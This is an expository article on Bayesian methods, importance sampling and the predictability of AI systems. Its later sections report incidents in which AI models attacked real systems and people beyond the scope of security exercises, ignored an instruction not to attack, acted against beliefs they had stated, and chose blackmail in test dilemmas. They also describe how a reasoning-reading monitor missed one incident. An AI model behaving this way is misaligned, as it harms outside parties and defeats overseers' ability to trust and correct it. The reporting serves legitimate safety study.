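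That ensemble was 95.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with a log loss of 0.15. The ensemble in Sommer and Rügamer's table had the same design and was 90% accurate on the same collection, with a log loss of 0.30. The two were trained differently, so we can't tell from these figures whether sampling is better. They do show that the ensemble that sampling outperformed was far from the best available, and that better ordinary training can matter more than the choice between sampling and ensembles.

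Ensembles have limits too. The average gap between the stronger ensemble's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points to 20.6 on the most heavily corrupted images. The benefit of ensembles also depends on the kind of data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that classify items using the links between them. An ensemble raised the likelihood of the test data by less than 1%, compared with roughly 20% in image recognition. Doubling the ensemble from five networks to ten made almost no difference.

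### Cold posteriors

Around 2020, researchers noticed that Bayesian neural networks often predicted better with a sharper posterior than Bayes' rule gives. They sharpened it by raising it to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. T = 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, while T = 0.5 squares the odds between any two settings of the network's weights, so 4:1 becomes 16:1. The improvement at temperatures below 1 is called the *cold posterior effect*. It is awkward for Bayesians because, if the prior and likelihood are correct, no other temperature should give better predictions on average than T = 1.

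Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the effect to two common practices in image recognition. Engineers often train on flipped and cropped copies of each image, which add information that the standard likelihood omits. The standard likelihood also assumes more label errors than carefully checked collections contain. In both cases, the posterior gives the data too little weight, and cooling compensates. Crude approximations are another cause. Duffield and colleagues trained a network of 2.7 million weights to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Cooling helped a great deal with Laplace and variational approximations, but very little with sampling. The effect is therefore a reason to distrust particular likelihoods and approximations more than Bayes' rule itself.

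### Is a posterior over weights the right target?

Fisher and Marzouk found that a Bayesian neural network's predictions need not become more certain with more data if the network grows along with its training set. They studied two-layer networks with a special prior that let them calculate the predictions exactly, and constructed 1,000 settings of the inner weights that fitted the training data equally well. The settings disagreed about new inputs, and the spread of the predictions grew when the number of inputs, the width of the network and the training set all increased in proportion. One likely reason is that the number of weights grows faster than the number of training examples. A network with 100 inputs, 70 neurons and 70 training examples has 101 weights per example, while one with ten times as many of each has 1,001.

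The prior in this experiment allowed only the specially constructed settings, and predictions showed some signs of narrowing under a more ordinary prior. But if the result holds more widely, an approximation that makes confident and accurate predictions is not close to the true posterior, and may predict well partly because of what it leaves out. Fisher and Marzouk suggest that the full Bayesian forecast may itself be poorly calibrated. Near-exact posteriors also failed on corrupted images, which suggests that a more faithful approximation does not always predict better.

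A network's weights can also be uncertain in ways that don't affect its predictions. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output, so a layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. If the network has more neurons than it needs, one neuron's contribution can also be split between two in any proportion. Rügamer (2026) shows in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* that uncertainty about weights can therefore persist with unlimited data, even when the function the network computes is fully known. Fisher and Marzouk found a different problem, in which the predictions themselves disagree.

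*Beyond NNGP* (2026) analyses the posterior over functions instead of weights, since only the function affects predictions. Different weights can produce the same function, but this redundancy causes no error in principle, because a perfect average over weights would give the same predictions. In practice, it makes sampling hard to check, because two chains with very different weights may have reached different functions or the same one. Sommer and Rügamer say that the usual convergence tests are uninformative when applied to weights and can mislead when applied to functions.

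### From millions of weights to frontier models

Most sampling experiments involve millions of weights, and the largest in Sommer and Rügamer's comparison sampled 218 million. Leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, but a model with a trillion weights would be about 4,600 times as large. At two bytes per weight, saving 1,000 sampled versions of it would take 2,000 terabytes. Sommer and Rügamer note that a company able to train such a model could afford to store many versions. Running 1,000 of them to produce every word would be much harder to justify. They also say that the benefits for open-ended text are still unclear, since a model can be uncertain about the next word simply because many words would do. They expect more benefit in tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as sorting patients by urgency.

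One recommendation for large models is to sample only a small part of the weights, as Duffield and colleagues did with under 3% of Llama 3. This makes sampling feasible, but all the samples share the remaining weights, which are more than 97% of the model. If those weights encode a shortcut or a false belief, the samples may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like knowledge. Nobody has yet sampled all the weights of a frontier model, so it is unknown how many of its confident errors a fuller posterior would reveal.

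## Can learned guesses and explicit inference be combined?

Finding a posterior is usually much harder than checking a proposed one, because it requires searching through all the hypotheses. A trained network can therefore guess which hypotheses are plausible, and an explicit model can correct the guesses. Alternatively, a language model can write the probabilistic model and ordinary software can do the calculation, or a small Bayesian program can decide when to query language models and when to stop.

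### A network proposes and an explicit model checks

*Importance sampling* is the standard way to correct such guesses. A program draws samples from a distribution that is easy to sample, called the proposal, and gives each sample a weight:

weight = prior × likelihood / probability under the proposal

Hypotheses that the network proposes too often get low weights and those it proposes too rarely get high weights, so weighted averages over the samples approximate averages over the posterior.

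Suppose a bad batch arrives and an engineer sets the explicit model's prior to 0.20, but the network from the original production line still gives a flagged part a 0.154 probability of being defective. The weight for "defective" is 0.20 × 0.90/0.154 = 1.17, and the weight for "good" is 0.80 × 0.05/0.846 = 0.047. Out of 1,000 samples from the network, about 154 are "defective", with a total weight of 180, and 846 are "good", with a total weight of 40. The weighted samples give the correct probability, 180/220 = 0.818, without retraining the network.

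The weights also show how good the proposal was. The *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Four equal weights give 16/4 = 4, so all four samples count fully. Weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 169/103 = 1.64, because one sample has most of the weight. Dividing the effective sample size by the number of samples gives the *sample efficiency*. On the bad batch, the network's 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 228, an efficiency of 23%.

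### Black holes and neutron stars

The best-developed use of this design is in gravitational-wave astronomy. Detectors pick up ripples in space-time from colliding black holes or neutron stars, and physicists use these signals to infer the objects' masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. Conventional sampling takes hours to days per event, according to *BilbyFlow* (Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues, 2026). In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) instead generated proposals with DINGO, a network they had trained on simulated signals.

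DINGO suits this role because it can calculate the probability it gives to each sample, which the weights require. Its training also heavily penalises it for giving almost no probability to a region where the posterior has some, the reverse of the usual penalty in variational inference. DINGO therefore tends to spread its samples too widely rather than too narrowly, which is preferable here because importance sampling can give unnecessary samples a low weight but can't supply missing ones.

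On one real event, DINGO's results differed noticeably from those of a standard sampler. Reweighting reduced the average gap between them from 0.009 to 0.0007 nats. Dax and colleagues then analysed 42 black-hole mergers with two models of the signal. Standard samplers would have taken several months per event with the more detailed model.

Later networks are faster or more flexible. In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) trained a single network, DINGO-T1, that can handle missing detectors and different frequency ranges. Their experiments would previously have required 94 separate networks. Pinchbeck and colleagues built BilbyFlow, a package meant to make the method easier to use.

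| Network | Real events | Median efficiency | Time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINGO, simpler signal model | 42 | 10.9% | Usually under an hour |
| DINGO, detailed signal model | 42 | 4.4% | About 10 hours |
| DINGO-T1 | 48 | 4.2% | Under 10 minutes |
| BilbyFlow | 38 | 7% | 3 minutes to 1.5 hours for 29 events, up to 35 hours for the others |

An efficiency of 4% is good enough in practice. The collaboration that runs the detectors asks for 5,000 effective samples, which takes about 120,000 proposals at that rate, and computers can check these in parallel. The figures also can't be used to rank the networks, because the 2022 study used only two detectors, and adding a detector makes the posterior narrower and so harder for a network to match. On events from the same two detectors, DINGO-T1's median efficiency was 11%.

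Speed matters most for neutron star mergers, because they also emit light that telescopes have to find quickly. In 2017, astronomers found the source of one merger signal 11 hours after it arrived. *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that infers all 17 properties of a merger in one second. Its efficiency on the 2017 signal was 10.8%, compared with about 0.1% for the conventional analysis. It typically reduced the area of sky that telescopes would have to search by about 30% compared with the fast approximate method used for alerts.

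### What the efficiency reveals

A low efficiency can be a sign that something is wrong, and the networks trained on orbits could not provide such a sign. When Dax and colleagues gave DINGO a burst of detector noise with no signal in it, the efficiency was about 0.001%. It was about 0.01% for signals they had corrupted to mislead the network. But a low efficiency doesn't identify the cause, since DINGO also did poorly on some ordinary signals near the edge of its training range.

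The correction may also be useless when it is most needed. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) tested DINGO on simulated signals for a planned space-based detector. In one case the efficiency was 0.05%, so 100,000 proposed samples would give an effective sample size of only 50, and the corrected posterior was still mostly statistical noise. The low efficiency showed that the correction had failed, but getting an accurate posterior would have required a better proposal or a conventional sampler.

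High efficiency can be misleading if the network misses part of the posterior. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states that the corrected estimates converge on the right values if the proposal covers the whole posterior. Suppose the right posterior is 70% bad metal and 30% sensor drift, but the network proposes only bad metal. Every sample gets the same weight, so the efficiency is 100% even though 30% of the posterior is missing.

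Dax and colleagues checked for this problem by estimating P(D), the overall probability of the data. The estimate comes out too low if the proposal misses a region. They repeated it with a proposal built from a conventional sampler's output, and the two results agreed closely. The agreement is reassuring, although they acknowledge that the test was not fully independent.

High efficiency also does not protect against a false explicit model. In the drifted-sensor example, with the defect rate back at 1%, the network proposes 0.154 and the explicit model still uses a false-alarm rate of 5%. The weights are 0.009/0.154 for "defective" and 0.0495/0.846 for "good", which are equal. The efficiency is therefore 100%, and the check confirms 0.154 even though the right answer is 0.043. Importance sampling corrects the network only where it differs from the explicit model, so it does not correct mistakes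 they share.

### A mistake in the likelihood

This happened in gravitational-wave astronomy. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), which describes the methods behind a catalogue of detections, reports that five standard analysis programs used a wrong likelihood. Before an analysis, physicists fade the data in and out at the ends of each segment, which removes some noise. The programs adjusted the likelihood for the missing noise, which was a mistake because the fading doesn't affect the part of the data that contains the signal.

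The mistake had the same effect as raising the likelihood to a power above 1, the opposite of the tempering that SafeBayes uses. The power was at most 1.14 in the first three observing runs. It would have reached 1.45 with the longer fades of the fourth run, but the collaboration found the error before producing its final results. For a bell-shaped posterior with a weak prior, credible intervals are about 6% too narrow at a power of 1.14 and about 17% too narrow at 1.45.

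The two programs that Dax and colleagues used to validate DINGO in 2022 were among the five. According to Kofler and colleagues, the 2022 study had the same mistake in its own likelihood, which probably lowered its efficiencies. Comparing its results with those of the standard programs therefore couldn't have revealed the error. If DINGO's training simulations were free of the error, the reweighting made the network's intervals too narrow.

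Testing calibration can reveal this kind of mistake. Talbot, Biscoveanu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference with finite time series II*, simulated signals from known distances and counted how often the credible intervals contained the true distance. They found that even a power of 1.45 takes hundreds of simulated events to detect reliably, more than researchers usually run, so earlier tests had missed the error.

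Once physicists knew about the mistake, they could correct old results by importance sampling, using the wrong posterior as the proposal for the right one. This worked well for short fades, and about 40% of the samples survived in one test. With the longest fade, only 0.7% survived, because the wrong posterior was too narrow and contained few samples from the edges of the right one. In the collaboration's comparisons, the error had made little difference to the posteriors.

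The catalogue also reports that, in results from the first three runs, the prior for calibration errors in the two LIGO detectors effectively had the wrong sign. Physicists noticed the mistake when one signal allowed them to infer a detector's calibration directly. In both cases the assumption was explicit and fairly simple to correct, but the mistake had gone unnoticed for years.

### When there is no likelihood to check against

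Importance sampling needs a likelihood that a computer can calculate. Scientists in fields such as epidemiology and economics often have only a simulator, which can generate data but involves too many random steps to calculate the probability of a given result. They can still train a network on simulated data to estimate the hidden quantities, a method called *simulation-based inference*, but they cannot calculate importance weights.

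Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, shows that the learned posteriors can be overconfident. Delaunoy argues that overconfidence is worse than underconfidence in science because it can lead researchers to reject a true hypothesis, while underconfidence can only stop them from rejecting a false one. One remedy, called balancing, changes the network's training to favour posteriors that are calibrated or too wide. Another uses a Bayesian neural network, which also helps when the simulator is so slow that there are few training examples. Both remedies make the network a more cautious approximation to the simulator, but they do not help much if the simulator is a poor model of the world, because a network that is well calibrated on simulated data can still be confidently wrong about real data.

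One remedy for this second problem is to model the difference between the simulator and the real data. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters as the origin* (2026) used DINGO for most of the events it studied. DINGO assumes bell-shaped noise, but some recordings contained glitches that don't fit this assumption. The researchers inferred what each glitch might have looked like, subtracted 100 plausible versions separately from the data, analysed each result and combined the posteriors. This accounts for uncertainty about a glitch, but only after someone has noticed the glitch.

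Dax and colleagues suggest in the neutron-star paper that a network could instead train on realistic detector noise, and so learn irregularities that no known formula describes. But the importance weights depend on a formula for the noise, so without one, physicists could not use them to catch the network's mistakes.

### A language model writes the explicit model

Physicists wrote the explicit model used to check DINGO's results. Everyday questions usually have no such model, but a language model could write one. Large Language Bayes has a language model write many candidate models, then weights each by how well it fits the data and how likely the language model was to propose it.

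Suppose an engineer tells such a system that a sensor flagged 207 of the last 1,000 parts, and asks how probable it is that a flagged part is defective. Nine out of ten of the language model's drafts assume that the defect rate has changed, and the tenth assumes that the sensor's false-alarm rate has changed. Both kinds of draft treat every value of the changed rate as equally probable beforehand. The first kind fits the 207 flags only about 1.16 times as well as the second. Combined with the 9:1 split between drafts, this gives odds of about 10.5:1 in favour of a changed defect rate. The two kinds of draft put the probability that a flagged part is defective at 0.80 and 0.04, and weighting these by the odds gives the system's answer of 0.73.

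If the sensor has drifted, this answer is badly wrong, even though the software made no mistake. The wrong explanation gets almost all its weight from how often the language model proposes it, so a learned heuristic has become the prior. If an inspector opens 20 flagged parts and finds one defective, the odds shift towards sensor drift by a factor of more than ten billion. But if none of the drafts had mentioned the sensor, no amount of data could have produced the right explanation.

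This design therefore catches calculation errors and gives little weight to drafts that fit the data much worse than others. It does not catch an omission that all the drafts share, or a misreading of the question that happens to fit the data. But people can read the drafts, and an engineer who knew about sensors might notice what was missing.

A system could also combine learned rules explicitly without a full probabilistic model. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) proposes recoding text to make the relationships in it explicit, which would help a language model learn rules such as "people take revenge on those who harm their friends". The system could then chain the rules with a guarantee on how often the result is right. If two rules are each right at least 90% of the time, both are right at least 80% of the time, even if their errors are related.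 The guarantee weakens quickly as rules are added, and for ten such rules the lower bound is zero. It also assumes that new cases resemble the training data. The proposal has yet to be tested in a large language model.

### A Bayesian layer around black boxes

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, propose leaving language models as they are and putting the explicit inference in a *controller*. This program decides which model or tool to consult next, and when to stop or refer the matter to a person. They argue that a posterior over a language model's weights would take too much computation and is the wrong quantity for these decisions. Next-word probabilities are a poor substitute, because a model can assign its next word a high probability while the outcome of the task is uncertain. The controller therefore tracks a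 few quantities that matter for the decision, such as whether a piece of code works.

In their main example, several AI agents help to write a computer program. One writes code, one finds similar examples, one looks for security problems, and a test runner checks the result. Let y be the outcome, either "passes all the tests" or "fails at least one". After agent i sends message z, the controller updates its belief r(y):

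new r(y) ∝ old r(y) × p_i(z | y)^α_i

Here p_i(z | y) is the probability that agent i would send message z if the outcome were y. The controller learns it from past tasks whose outcomes are known. Raising the likelihood to the power α_i gives less weight to messages from an unreliable agent.

Suppose the code has a 50% chance of passing, and an AI reviewer approves it. This reviewer has approved 80% of the code that passed and 30% of the code that failed. With α = 1, the approval multiplies the odds of passing by 0.8/0.3 = 2.67, which raises the probability to 73%.

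The controller then compares the costs of its options. Suppose releasing faulty code costs £20, having a programmer check and fix it costs £4, and running all the tests costs £1.

| Option after one approval | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release the code now | 0.27 × £20 = £5.45 |
| Refer it to a programmer | £4.00 |
| Run the tests, and refer it only if it fails | £1 + 0.27 × £4 = £2.09 |

The controller should run the tests. In general, it should gather more information only when the expected benefit outweighs the resources needed to get it. With these numbers, it should release the code untested only if the probability of passing is above 0.94.

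### Choosing the next question

A controller can also choose questions by their *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer would reduce the entropy of the controller's beliefs on average. Suppose eight animals are equally probable in a game of 20 Questions. A yes-or-no question that splits them four and four gains 1 bit, while one that separates a single animal from the other seven gains only 0.54 bits. A question can have an unpredictable answer and still not be useful. If the answer to "Is it friendly?" is equally likely to be yes or no for every animal, the controller can't predict the answer, but the answer doesn't change the probability of any animal.

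BED-LLM, a system by Choudhury and colleagues, chooses a language model's questions in this way. Filbry and colleagues based their version of 20 Questions on the same group's work, which they cite as the closest example of an external program that makes a language model follow Bayesian updates. The calculation is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. If the model is wrong about which animals swim, the controller will choose bad questions and misinterpret the answers.

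### What the controller misses

Papamarkou and colleagues warn that messages are often correlated, especially if they come from the same model or rely on the same documents. Suppose the controller asks the reviewer about the same code three times and gets three approvals. If the controller treats the approvals as independent, the odds that the code passes rise to 19:1, a probability of 0.95. Releasing the code now appears to cost £1.00 on average, compared with £1.20 for testing it first, so the controller skips the tests. But if the repeated approvals added no information, the probability is still 0.73 and the expected cost of releasing the code is £5.45.

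As with the copied sensor readings, no single value of α works for both one approval and three approvals. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest better options, such as letting the likelihood of a message depend on earlier messages, or adding a hidden variable for errors that messages share. Both require data on how often the agents are wrong at the same time.

One of their suggestions for setting α would need some adjustment. It gives each agent a weight that falls exponentially with its total prediction loss on past tasks. This total grows every time the controller consults the agent, so if two agents are equally accurate, the one it consults more often gets a lower weight. An average loss would avoid this, but it still wouldn't show whether an accurate agent's second message added anything to its first.

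The learned likelihoods can also go out of date, the same problem as with the drifting sensor. If an update to the reviewer, a language model, makes it approve 60% of faulty code instead of 30%, an approval should raise the probability of passing only to 0.57, but the controller will still calculate 0.73. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend monitoring calibration and responding to signs of drift by tempering the probability updates more strongly or referring more cases to people. Such monitoring depends on learning the outcomes soon enough, which is easy for code with tests but hard for advice whose results take years to appear.

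The controller can still catch many errors that an agent would make alone. A mistaken approval does little harm if the controller then runs the tests, and an agent with a poor record has less influence. The controller is more likely to miss errors that agents share and outcomes that the designers left out. In another of the paper's examples, agents consider three possible causes of a system failure: a memory leak, a timing error and a change in outside software. If the real cause is a faulty disk, the controller can only divide probability among three wrong answers.

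### Would prompting be enough?

Many engineers coordinate agents by giving a language model written instructions, with no explicit probabilities. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that this works well for short or low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that an explicit controller would do better. They expect such a controller to become useful as tasks get longer and mistakes more serious, but their examples are designs without measured results. Other methods, such as reinforcement learning, can also train a system to make good decisions without an explicit posterior.

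Filbry and colleagues go further and suggest that language models may make separate programs for updating beliefs unnecessary, because models that can reason and run code did so well in their tests. This is plausible for the calculation itself, which takes only a few lines of code in the reviewer example. But a language model would need the same information as the controller, including how often each agent is wrong and how often several are wrong together. The prompt supplied all the probabilities in the protein game, but in ordinary use someone has to estimate them from past outcomes, whichever program does the calculation.

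## Which kind of system is easier to predict?

People who oversee a system may want to predict what it will answer, when its answers will be wrong, and whether it will act on the beliefs it reports. A system can be easy to predict in one of these ways and hard to predict in another. For example, after the sensor on the production line drifted, any engineer could have calculated the explicit model's answer in advance, but the calculation would not have shown that the answer was wrong.

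### What will it answer?

The production-line network always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone with a copy can find its answer to a case by running it. Predicting its answers to cases nobody has thought of is harder, because there is no short description of the network to reason from.

Language models are also hard to predict because they usually pick each word at random, according to the probabilities they give to the possible next words, so the same prompt can lead to different results. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester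 who did only five runs would have had a 31% chance of missing this behaviour. Repeated tests can show how often a model does something, but not what it will do on a particular run.

### When will it be wrong?

Overseers don't need to foresee every error if they can use a model's confidence to decide which answers to doubt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) measured this by giving 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asking how probable it was that each answer was right. Some questions needed careful arithmetic, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. Some had answers that were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

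The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and nearly always stated either about 25% or more than 80%. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones.

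A human volunteer with a minute per question and internet access scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. However, the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% throughout. The volunteer therefore gained much more from knowing which answers to doubt, which is the skill that matters for oversight.

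A model can also warn people by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. It declines to answer or only partly answers the other 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

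For Gemini 4 Carbon, that figure is only 4%, so the model is wrong on at most 4% of all the questions. Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone who wants the most right answers, but an overseer may prefer Carbon because it rarely guesses wrongly. A low figure doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model could get one by declining almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third-lowest figure, at 8%.

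Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking the model for it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) took the probabilities that GPT-4o, an older model, gave to its answers and rescaled them to improve their calibration. When answers were grouped by confidence, the error rate fell steadily as confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97. This confidence was also the best predictor of when the model would decline to answer, which it did about half the time at a confidence of 77%. Confidence forecasts averages well, but if 80% of the answers in a group are right, their similar confidence levels don't show which 20% are wrong. Companies also often restrict access to these probabilities.

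### Confident answers that don't last

A model's confidence in one setting may not carry over to another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context to the prompts, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after several other agents agreed on that name. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because other agents' answers can be evidence. But the 30 correct answers in a row did not show how easily the added context would change the model's answer.

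Xu and colleagues could partly predict which answers would last by asking the model about neighbouring facts, such as other details of Viana's career. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the neighbouring questions. If the model answers the main question correctly every time, and two neighbouring questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

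When given one piece of misleading context, the Qwen3 model lost 17.6 points of accuracy on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. A version that reasons before answering lost 11.3 and 22.6 points, respectively. Neighbouring questions therefore help identify fragile answers, although some high-scoring answers also changed.

### Will it act on what it says?

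Wu's two imaginary machines reported the same probabilities, but only one used them to choose its responses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether language models act on the probabilities they report. The researchers described patients to a model and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

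If a model's stated probability contains everything it has inferred about whether a patient is ill, its decision should add no further information. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses 40 and rules out the disease in the other 60. If the decisions add no information, about 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 should be ill. If instead 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 are ill, the decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. The test doesn't require knowing how the model weighs missed cases against false diagnoses, because that weighting should be the same for all 100 patients.

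All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but the gaps were often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. A second test checked whether decisions shifted consistently towards treating patients as ill as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations, six were inconclusive, and Llama clearly failed on fever. For the stronger models, a stated probability is a useful but incomplete guide to the decision. Passing both tests would not rule out deception, because a model could misreport its beliefs in a way that still fits its decisions.

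### Two studies of real incidents

The gap can be much wider on long tasks. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. They tended to discount or misread considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when Anthropic showed them the same evidence without the rest of the task. The model's reading of the evidence therefore depended on whether it was in the middle of the task.

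Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Relying on a model's stated beliefs can also mislead automatic monitoring. A monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the events as not real based on that reasoning. Other monitors would have caught the incident. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no indication of misconduct this severe.

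AISI (2026) investigated its own incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. For the full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared what Mythos 5 said with what it did. They recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target. As they added information, Mythos 5 said more often that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often, including in every sample with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

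Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the target was real. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test of its conduct, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test.

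A system's actions depend on how much weight it gives to each outcome as well as on its beliefs, so a system that calls an action harmful and takes it anyway may still have consistent beliefs. The controller in the code-review example releases code untested only if the probability of passing is above 0.94. If faulty code cost £200 instead of £20, this threshold would be 0.995. Someone who knew that the controller's belief was 0.97 could not predict its choice without also knowing the costs. For the same reason, even an accurate report of an AI system's beliefs would not be enough to predict its actions.

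### Does good conduct carry over?

Developers can try to make a model's conduct more predictable by training it to behave well. But as with shortcuts, the model may do well on cases that resemble its training by following a narrow rule. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for the AI's choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

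However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. It also made the test less useful, because a model could do well on it without behaving much better elsewhere. Training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice generalized further. It matched the best result on the test with 28 times less training text, and the resulting model had the best overall score in an audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

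Teaching principles and reasons therefore seems to make good conduct extend to more situations. But the trained model is still a neural network, and these results don't show that its stated reasons drive its choices. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their methods work and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

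### Is a calculation easier to predict?

The main argument for explicit inference is that the prior, the data and the model determine the answer. Anyone who has all three can recalculate it, often for a whole range of cases at once. On the production line, a higher defect rate always makes a flagged part more likely to be defective, so for any defect rate between 1% and 20%, the explicit model will give an answer between 0.154 and 0.818. Testing a network at only those two rates would not rule out a strange answer at 7%.

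This makes an explicit model's answers easier to predict, but not necessarily its errors, so people still have to check its calibration against real outcomes, as they do with a language model. Its actions are predictable only if it follows a stated decision rule, as the controller does.

Approximation can make even the answer hard to predict. Gillis and Trappenberg note that approximations that take little compute often differ substantially from the most exact posteriors available, and that sampling is sensitive to its settings. Random sampling error alone is manageable. In the example with bad metal and sensor drift, where the exact forecast is 0.59, the average of 1,000 independent samples would be between 0.56 and 0.61 about 95% of the time. But a sampler stuck on one peak gives about 0.82 or 0.04, depending on the peak. Engineers can reproduce either answer if they save the starting point,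 but they could not have predicted it from the prior, the data and the model.

If a language model writes the hypotheses, the wording of the prompt can also change the answer. If a different wording had made the defect rate and the sensor equally common explanations in the earlier system's drafts, its answer would have been 0.45 instead of 0.73, even with the same data and a correct calculation. The same problem arises if a language model supplies the probabilities, since models often give incoherent probabilities in separate conversations. Some models are less sensitive to wording than others. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 how their probabilities would be scored changed their answers about as much as asking again did, while Llama's answers changed much more.

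A system's behavior also depends on the model people choose. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the same variation can count as chance or as lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), depending on the class of models and the inputs. Two teams that chose different models for the same data could therefore report different amounts of epistemic uncertainty. If their systems asked for help whenever this uncertainty was high, they could do so in different cases.

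These objections are strongest when a system builds a new model for every question. If engineers save the hypotheses, the prior and the approximation settings, rewording a prompt can no longer change them, and people can calculate later answers from the saved version. This is practical for a production line, where the same question comes up thousands of times. But an AI agent that keeps meeting new kinds of situations needs new hypotheses, so its answers can be no more predictable than the process that proposes those hypotheses.

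## Is an explicit posterior easier for people to inspect and correct?

By the early 2010s, writers on AI ethics and safety were arguing that people can inspect a Bayesian network more easily than a neural network. Suppose a rejected applicant sues a bank, claiming that its loan software discriminates by race, although the software isn't given anyone's race. Auditors may never learn why a neural network prefers some applicants, but they can see which variables affect a Bayesian network's decision, and might discover that it uses past addresses in poor neighbourhoods. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, notes that many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. It quotes Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that safety engineers distrust neural networks even when they are very accurate on the available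 data.

### What an inspector can read and change

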